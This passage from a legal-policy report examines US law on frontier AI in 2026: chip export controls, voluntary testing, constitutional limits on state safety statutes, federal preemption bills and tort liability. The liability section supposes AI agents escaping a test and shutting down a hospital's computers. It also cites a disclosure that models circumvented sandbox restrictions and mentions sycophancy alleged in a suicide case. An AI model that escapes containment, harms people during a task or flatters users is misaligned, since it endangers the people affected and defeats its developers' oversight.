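The reasoning also extends well beyond AI. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) points out that a software company's ability to cut off a customer who hasn't paid could make it a supply-chain risk. Congress could fix this by amending § 4713 to require hostile intent or to exempt limits that a supplier has openly disclosed.

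The government could also lose these powers if it uses them to punish a developer. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Defense Production Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" for a strong Act (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)).

### Export controls and rented chips

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send controlled goods, software or technology abroad. The department has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to more countries because buyers were using them as transit points (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023).

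In January 2025 the department also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) says that officials would have presumed against approval except for exports to a list of friendly countries. The Trump administration never enforced this part of the AI Diffusion Rule, and formally withdrew the whole rule in November 2026. Officials can still restrict a particular model, as they did when their orders kept the EU from testing Mythos for months.

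The rule that replaced it, released on 16 November, deals with rented computing power. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in places such as Malaysia. Commerce now requires a licence if an exporter knows that chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other restricted countries. The requirement also applies if the data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive.

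The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This measure is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. With 16-bit numbers, the limit is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A customer at the limit would need more than four years of continuous computing to perform 10^26 operations, or about two years with 8-bit numbers. So the rule covers customers far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, including those that only want to run or adapt one.

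Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer. That is about 16 million units, so the rental needs a licence. Splitting the chips between two sites that share the work would not avoid this, because the rule counts "linked" data centres together. But the developer seems to stay under the limit if it rents 500 chips from each of two unconnected companies. This gap is more useful for running models than for training them, since training needs chips that communicate constantly.

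Commerce's authority for the rule is uncertain. It had advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It had also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Commerce now argues that a data centre "transfers" its chips when it starts using them for a prohibited purpose. The statute supports this argument, because it defines a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use. Commerce also says its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief.

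After *Loper Bright*, a judge would give little weight to an interpretation of the law that the agency adopted only recently. But a company may struggle to get a court to review that interpretation, because the export statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. A challenger would probably have to show that the department plainly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Congress may settle the matter first. By 1 December, lawmakers wanted to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on remote access to the most advanced chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

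Enforcement has been a bigger problem than legal authority. The Commerce Department spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of smuggling chips. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce did not restrict exports to Megaspeed until 23 November 2026.

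Officials can also use their discretion to approve sales. By May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. That is more than a thousand times the number a Chinese company can now rent without a licence. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipments of its H200 chips to China.

Even well-enforced chip controls do not make American developers more careful. The controls may slow a foreign rival, but they do not require American companies to use the extra time for safety work.

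### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency investigate, block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. President Biden used it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI and chips, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. The Commerce Department also relied on the act in 2024 when it proposed requiring cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those that train large models.

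A president could probably use this power within days to freeze payments to a foreign group that was running a stolen model, or to stop American cloud companies from serving it. The power is much weaker against a Californian developer that trains a dangerous model with its own money and has American customers. A foreign shareholder might provide a legal connection, but the threat must still come largely from abroad.

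The Act also protects trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 a federal court relied partly on that exception when it blocked restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Someone who publishes model weights could argue that the weights are informational materials too, and no court has settled the question. The Supreme Court's tariff decision also concerned this Act, and it leaves presidents less room to find new powers in the Act's general language.

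### What the government obtains by agreement

The government has learned most of what it knows about the dangerous abilities of new models through voluntary testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, makes agreements with developers to test their models. According to the National Law Review, the tests are unclassified and focus on cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. A developer can let the center test a model before release, when problems can still be fixed. The developer can also refuse, and the center cannot block a release.

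Developers have reason to cooperate because they want government customers and know that officials have harsher powers. Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos before making the model available outside the company, even though the Department of War had excluded Anthropic a month earlier. The California court noted that Anthropic also put substantial resources into securing critical software, at no cost to national security agencies. Its conduct is good evidence of what voluntary cooperation can achieve with a willing company, but it is little help in predicting what a reckless one would do.

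In early May 2026, after previews of Mythos, the administration considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. The administration instead issued an executive order on voluntary early access to new models. Nobody had reported a compulsory clearance system by early December.

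A compulsory system would have had an obvious legal problem. A statute lets the Food and Drug Administration keep a medicine off the market, but Congress has passed no such statute for AI models. The plan would also have needed protection against misuse, because the order under discussion could have restricted companies' efforts to block government use of their models. The order might then have given officials a veto over dangerous releases while weakening developers' own limits on how their models are used.

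On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that ignored it would break the law only if it also broke another rule, such as the ban on deceptive business practices that the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

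Agencies could make the promises legally binding without new legislation by writing them into their procurement contracts. Any developer that wanted to sell to the government would then need to have the promised auditor and board committee.

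## Constitutional limits and the contest between federal and state law

The federal government has few compulsory powers over frontier models, so most of the duties that bind American developers come from state statutes. A court can block a state statute if it violates the federal Constitution or if a valid federal law displaces it. Courts have had little chance to apply either ground to frontier safety statutes, so drafters have to reason from cases on other subjects, such as advertising, encryption and pork sales.

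### How a developer gets a statute blocked

A developer usually sues the attorney general who would enforce the statute, often before it takes effect, and asks for a preliminary injunction. The developer must show that it will probably win and that, without the injunction, it would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. If the judge agrees, the state cannot enforce the statute during the case, which can take years.

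How easily a state can defend a law depends on the right at stake. A state can usually defend an economic regulation by giving a rational reason for it. If a law restricts or compels speech because of its content, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would do so. States seldom pass this test. Courts often apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that restrict speech only as a side effect. The state must then show that the law serves an important interest and fits that interest reasonably closely.

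Drafters can limit how much of a statute is lost in a constitutional challenge by putting the duty to secure model weights, the duty to test and the duty to publish in separate clauses. A judge who finds one clause unconstitutional can often remove it and leave the rest, so if the publication clause fails, the other two will probably survive.

Alex Mark, who studied these risks as a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers plan for challenges based on free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. That amendment guarantees due process, which prevents a state from punishing people under a rule too vague to follow. A developer could argue that SB 53's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk", which has no baseline, is too vague. But courts tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses than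 in criminal law.

### Making a developer publish its safety framework

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a state must justify making a company publish something. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), Ohio required lawyers who advertised no-win-no-fee services to mention that losing clients might still owe costs. The Supreme Court upheld this requirement under a lenient test, which let the state require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the lawyer's own services if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as public health.

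The Court refused to apply that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about services available from the state, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice did not concern the centres' own services and that abortion was a controversial subject. The majority added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

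*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case closer to AI, concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that these reports went beyond ordinary commercial disclosure because they made a company take positions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement probably unconstitutional. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a duty to assess whether online services exposed children to harmful material. The First Amendment applied even though those assessments were confidential, so a drafter can't avoid the problem just by sending reports to officials instead of the public.

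SB 53's framework contains several kinds of statement, and a court might treat them differently. "Outside evaluators had access to the model for 20 days" and "the model broke into the simulated network in three of ten attempts" are facts about the company's own product, so the lenient test probably covers them. "We consider the remaining risk of mass casualties acceptable" is an opinion about a disputed matter. A developer that rejects the idea of catastrophic AI risk could argue that California is making it discuss that risk on the state's terms.

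California can argue persuasively that the social media reports concerned decisions about other people's lawful opinions, whereas a framework concerns whether a product could help someone make a weapon. SB 53 also lets developers set their own thresholds and explain them in their own words. The argument is weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because it doesn't sell them and has no customers to inform about them. Most of the framework duty would probably survive a challenge, but drafters can improve its chances by requiring developers to disclose procedures, measurements and test results rather than judgements about what is acceptable. A duty to test models or secure their weights is safer still, because it mainly regulates conduct rather than speech.

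### Code, weights and answers

A law that stops a developer from publishing a model also raises the question of whether software is speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held 2–1 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech. The panel found the licensing scheme unconstitutional because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a new ruling. *Bernstein* is therefore well known but not binding.

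Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code is, because training produces them and nobody can read them as an explanation, but researchers do publish them to share their work. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed. A ban on publishing weights could survive on the same reasoning if it depended on the model's measured abilities, exempted research papers, and gave developers a fast decision and prompt access to a judge. A rule that only requires companies to protect unreleased weights from theft doesn't restrict anyone's speech.

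Whether a model's *answers* are speech matters for laws that require developers to train models to refuse dangerous requests. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide, the company argued that users had a right to receive what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground, saying she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The parties have since agreed to settle, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her ruling.

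Peter Salib, a law professor, defends the position she left open. His *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* argues that nobody with free-speech rights is communicating when a model answers a question, because the model has no such rights and the developer neither chooses the words nor knows them in advance. The argument is strong for a single answer but weaker for a model's general character, which developers shape deliberately. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination, it claimed that complying would mean "redesigning, retraining, or constraining" its Grok model to express the state's view of fairness, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

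Readers also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail, without relying on any right of the foreign senders. A court could use the same reasoning to protect people who want a chatbot's political opinions.

A narrow law on catastrophic risk could survive a First Amendment challenge even if a model's answers count as speech. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) upheld a ban on giving training and expert advice to designated terrorist groups, even though the plaintiffs wanted to teach the groups peaceful methods. A duty to make a model refuse detailed help with a biological weapon has a comparable purpose, and would be much easier to defend than a duty to make it refuse anything "harmful".

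### One state's rules for a national industry

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even when Congress has done nothing, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly prevents a state from favouring its own businesses over those of other states.

Opponents of state AI laws often argue more broadly that a state may not pass a law that controls business elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected most of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork, nearly all of it from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to rebuild their barns or stop selling in California. The Court upheld the law, which treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike.

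The main remaining test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices in *Ross* disagreed about when judges can make this comparison. xAI made both arguments against Colorado, complaining that the law applied to any system that affected even one resident, wherever the company had built or used it.

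SB 53 looks fairly safe after *Ross*. It treats developers alike wherever they are based, and a company that publishes one framework for California can use it everywhere. A state order to shut down a model is legally riskier. If California ordered a Texas developer to switch off a model that runs on Texas servers and serves customers in Florida, the developer could argue that *Ross* was about goods sold in California, whereas this order directly controls dealings wholly outside the state. The drafter could limit the order to service in California and to developers that operate there, although a partial shutdown would do little against an agent that can reach computers in California from anywhere.

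### Whether the government must pay for a shutdown

The Fifth Amendment requires federal and state governments to pay just compensation when they take private property for public use. If a government seized a model's weights to use them, it would almost certainly have to pay. An order to stop running the model leaves the weights with the developer, so courts would probably treat the order as regulation. To decide whether compensation is due, they would then apply *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the owner's loss, its reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

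Precedent favours the government in a real emergency. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had infected cedars cut down to save nearby apple orchards, and the Supreme Court did not require it to pay for the trees. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An AI developer would have a better claim to compensation if an order restricting its model lasted for years, or if officials acted on weak evidence and the model proved harmless.

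The most detailed shutdown power in a federal bill is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The steps would be as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, without warning if the danger is too close. It lasts at most 45 days.
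2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Each renewal of up to 90 days needs a new finding on current facts.
4. A federal court in Washington can review the final order quickly, but the order normally stays in force meanwhile.

A developer could therefore lose the use of its model for 135 days before the first renewal. For up to 45 of those days, no court could hear an ordinary challenge. The bill allows immediate claims that the shutdown power itself is unconstitutional, but it less clearly allows immediate claims that a particular order violated a developer's free-speech rights. That may be a weakness when the order stops someone from publishing model weights, since courts expect prompt review of a ban on publication. Disobeying an order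 could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violation would be a crime.

The bill has no compensation clause, so a developer seeking payment would have to bring a takings claim. Congress could provide for payment when an order turns out to have been unjustified, which would be fairer and might make officials less afraid of acting early. But if Congress paid for every shutdown, developers would bear less of the cost of building something dangerous. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes another bill from July 2026 that would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, so the question of compensation will arise whichever department holds the power.

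### Preemption without a statute

Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute. A court can also infer preemption when nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, when the state law obstructs a federal purpose, or when Congress has left no room for state rules. Congress used express preemption for airlines when it removed federal price controls and barred states from regulating fares, routes and services, as Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* recounts.

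In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, forced the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

President Trump then tried to get a similar result through the executive branch. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, contained several instructions:

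- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws and refer some of them to the task force.
- States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.
- The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission were to work on federal positions that might displace state rules.

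An executive order directs federal officials, so it can't displace a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said so immediately, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also records his later objections. The threat to withhold money is also open to challenge, because presidents generally can't impose grant conditions that Congress didn't authorise. A state that badly needs the money may still give in before a court decides.

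The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the founding memo's two main grounds for suing are that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override them. *Ross* weakened the first argument. The second requires a federal rule that conflicts with the state law, and hardly any federal rules cover frontier models.

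In Colorado, the department made a different argument. Two weeks after xAI sued, the department asked to join the case, arguing that the law violated equal protection because it pressed companies to avoid unequal outcomes between groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity. The court let it join. In May, before any court had ruled on the law, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one based on notices. The litigation may have contributed to that change, but it set no precedent.

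In August the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images. A judge was still considering an injunction when Constantin (2026) reported on the case in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Neither state's law was about catastrophic risk.

Other parts of the order moved slowly, and National Law Review found in May that the Commerce Department and the two commissions had not finished their work. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" if it conflicts with a federal scheme. After *Loper Bright*, a court would not have to accept the commission's view.

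A White House letter had more effect on frontier safety law. In February the administration wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above 10^26 operations. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration could discourage a legislature controlled by its own party without any power to preempt state law.

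By November the Justice Department had a second AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement against AI misuse (Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Three versions of a federal statute

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covered everything before deployment, including testing a model's safety and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States would have kept their general laws, their common law (judge-made law, including most tort law) and their rules on deployed systems.

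In return, large developers would have had to publish frameworks and admit licensed auditors every six months. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would help enforce the new rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

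The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. The FRONTIER Act would close several gaps in SB 53. It would count any loss of control or theft of weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would also require the largest developers to have an independent verification organization judge whether their safeguards are adequate, not just whether they have followed their own framework.

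It would also let Commerce raise the compute threshold above 10^26 operations but never lower it. This is a flaw because better methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires.

| Version | What states could not do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Regulate the development of any AI model | After three years, unless renewed |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports | No end date |
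| Trahan's outline, November | Keep rules in those areas that protect less than the federal ones | Text not yet published |

The July wording leaves several disputes for judges to settle. "New" could mean duties that a state creates after the bill passes, which would spare SB 53, or duties beyond the federal ones, which would not spare it. The ban on states "enforcing" such laws suggests the second meaning, but a drafter could settle this by adding one sentence.

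The three subjects are also narrower than they look. On a plain reading, a state could still require developers to secure their model weights, protect whistleblowers or, as California's advisers propose, shut down a dangerous model. Developers would argue that a state shutdown order obstructs the federal procedure, and that argument can succeed even where a bill preserves some state powers. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal safety statute expressly preserved ordinary lawsuits, but the Supreme Court still blocked a suit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with a federal plan to introduce airbags gradually.

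A more practical problem is that preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have at least a year to publish a federal framework. States might therefore lose the ability to enforce their rules before the federal replacements took effect. Congress could avoid this gap by ending each state duty only when the matching federal duty begins.

After the Democrats' victory in the November elections, Trahan published an outline on 19 November that changes the preemption clause so that stronger state laws remain in force. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

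### A floor and a ceiling

A federal floor is a minimum that states can exceed. The minimum wage works like this. A federal ceiling is also the most that a state may require. Suppose Congress gave developers seven days to report a loss of control. (The number is invented.)

| State deadline | Result under a federal ceiling | Result under a federal floor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days, as in California now | 7 days | 7 days |
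| 72 hours, as in New York | 7 days | 72 hours |
| 48 hours, as California's advisers propose | 7 days | 48 hours |
| No rule | 7 days | 7 days |

A floor is easier to apply to deadlines than to whole laws. A state might require developers to publish test results that federal law keeps confidential to prevent attackers from using them. The state could argue that its rule is more protective because outsiders can check the developer, while the developer could argue that it is less protective because attackers can use the results.

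Congress has to decide who settles such disputes. A federal agency would be quicker than the courts, but a hostile administration could use that power to block every strong state law. The Clean Air Act, for example, lets California set stricter rules for new cars only with a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency, and in June 2025 Trump signed resolutions cancelling three waivers. Congress could avoid much of this difficulty by letting every state rule stand unless a developer could not obey both that rule and federal law.

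### One national rule or state experiments

Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies cannot follow fifty different ones. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told a Washington panel on 1 December that states may define AI products differently and that small businesses could withdraw from difficult states (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster growth would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

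These costs have little bearing on catastrophic-risk laws, because those laws apply to a few very large companies and the three frontier statutes are nearly identical. A better argument for a national rule on catastrophic risk is that a model developed in one state can harm people in all of them, and people in Ohio have no vote on California's rules. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence about weapons and foreign attackers that states lack. Fiefia himself thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

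Another common argument for preemption is competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned reporters that a patchwork of state laws could amount to the country regulating itself into falling behind (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). But a strict national rule could slow developers more than three light state rules, so this is an argument for light regulation.

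The case for state experiments is that states have acted and Congress has not. Illinois restored the audits that California had dropped, and California began to revise its reporting rules within months of the Hugging Face breach. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the June draft's three-year freeze, partly because they expected companies to use it in court against other state laws. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI". Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned a minimum standard into a maximum.

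State experiments with AI law have limits, because legislators cannot wait for catastrophes to show which laws work best. They can compare other evidence, such as how many incidents developers report under each state's definition, or what auditors find. A federal floor that states can exceed preserves those comparisons while protecting people in states with no law. It gives companies less uniformity than they want, though a company that meets the strictest state's rules will usually meet the others.

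No version is certain to pass. The White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so Trump may veto a bill that keeps stricter state laws, and Democrats could not override the veto on their own. The new House majority is just as unlikely to accept a bill that preempts those laws. If neither side gives way, the state statutes remain in force.

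## Liability for damage, and insurance against it

Congress could preempt state statutes on frontier AI and still leave tort law in place, as the federal draft of June 2026 would have done. A person injured by an AI system can sue under tort law without waiting for a regulator or an attorney general to act.

Lawsuits sometimes expose dangers that legislators missed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Hyperdimensional's essay *For All Issues So Triable* says that one of the main issues in the case is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Neither the EU's AI Act nor SB 53 mentioned it. But sycophancy reached a court only after it had allegedly contributed to a death, and waiting for harm would be a bad way to learn about dangers such as engineered pandemics.

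### The steps of a negligence claim

Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a test and shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The family sues the developer for negligence.

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury normally owes other people a duty of reasonable care, so the family would have little trouble establishing a duty. A business that lost only money would find it much harder. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. Under that rule, the businesses that lost $2 billion in the imagined attack on a payment network might recover nothing in negligence, however careless the developer was.

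To prove breach, the family must name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Many judges follow *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If $2 million of monitoring would have removed a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5 billion loss, the monitoring was worth $5 million, and a careful developer would have paid for it. But courts do not treat a decision not to build the model as a precaution, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024). A developer that took every known precaution is therefore not negligent, even if nobody knew how to make the model safe.

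To prove causation, the family must show that the precaution would probably have prevented the death. Most of the evidence is in the developer's logs, which the family can demand through the court if the developer kept them.

*Foreseeability.* The harm was foreseeable if a reasonable company would have foreseen harm of this general kind, even if the developer did not foresee this particular attack.

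*Damages.* The family can claim lost income and some other losses, but nothing for the patients who might have died but didn't. American awards for a death also leave out most of what the victim's life was worth to the victim, an omission Weil criticises in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview.

### When a user commits the crime

Suing a developer over misuse is harder because a criminal directly caused the harm. Survivors and relatives of victims of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI over the gunman's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not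 Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). By 25 November the plaintiffs had amended their claims and OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Several suits over a mass shooting in Canada raise the question of whether a chatbot company must warn others about a dangerous user. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI told a federal court in California in November that the *Tarasoff* standard should not apply to it (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A chatbot company has no clinical training and has far more users than any therapist has patients, but it can search its users' conversations automatically.

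Older cases differ on whether a company can be liable for harm that criminals cause. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against fertiliser makers over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, in which the bombers made their explosive from ordinary fertiliser. In 2003 a federal judge let claims over the attacks of 11 September 2001 go ahead against the airlines and Boeing, because hijacking was one of the dangers that airport screening and cockpit doors were meant to guard against. The general rule in the Restatements, summaries of American law that courts often follow, is that a crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless.

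Under that rule, frontier AI frameworks help plaintiffs. A developer that has published its tests for biological weapons risk can hardly claim that it did not foresee a biological attack. The developer has a better argument on causation, because the attacker might have found the same help in a library or from a rival's model. Experts would have to tell the jury what the attacker could have done without the model, and researchers have not settled that question even in general.

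The plaintiff must also choose whom to sue. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it. In states with joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole award from any liable company, which then recovers the others' shares from them. Lawyers therefore have good reason to pursue the richest company, as they did when they sued DuPont over jaw implants.

Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. A Moody's Analytics report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* suggests that AI companies may get less protection from it, because their models help create the content.

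### When an agent acts on its own

If an employee had broken into the hospital's computers in the course of the job, the employer might have had to pay even if it had supervised the employee carefully. American courts treat software as a tool, so that rule does not cover an AI agent. The plaintiff has to find a careless human decision instead, such as connecting a test network to the internet or leaving it unwatched at night. Proposals to make AI systems themselves liable would need new law.

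Every incident weakens the developer's probable defense that nobody could have predicted what the agents did. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions". A developer will struggle to call another escape unforeseeable. The disclosure protects the company against claims by investors, but it also helps people who sue the company for injuries.

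### Defective products and dangerous activities

Two other kinds of claim might spare the plaintiff from proving carelessness.

| | Negligence | Product liability | Abnormally dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plaintiff must prove | Lack of reasonable care | A defect in the product | That the activity is dangerous even with care |
| Does it cover a model that the developer never released? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
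| Main difficulty with AI | Naming a precaution that would have worked | Showing that the model is a product and that a safer design existed | Persuading a judge to add AI to a short list |

Product liability is strict when one item is made differently from the rest, like a bottle with a cracked neck. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so a complaint about its behaviour is usually about design. For design defects, the Restatement of 1998 uses a test that weighs risks against benefits and asks whether a safer alternative was available. A plaintiff might show, for example, that a filter on questions about pathogens would have blocked an attacker with little effect on other users. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes this test as closer to negligence than to strict liability. California also lets some plaintiffs win by showing that a product was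 less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

In the Florida cases, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway let product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its answers. No appeals court has decided the point yet.

The law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting or keeping a pet tiger. The Restatement (Second) of Torts gives judges six factors to weigh when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous.

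| Factor | How it applies to a frontier model |
|---|---|
| A high risk of some harm | Disputed for most models; stronger for one that has already failed dangerous tests |
| Likelihood that the harm will be great | The plaintiff's best factor |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Strong if nobody can control the model; weak if a better test network would have stopped it |
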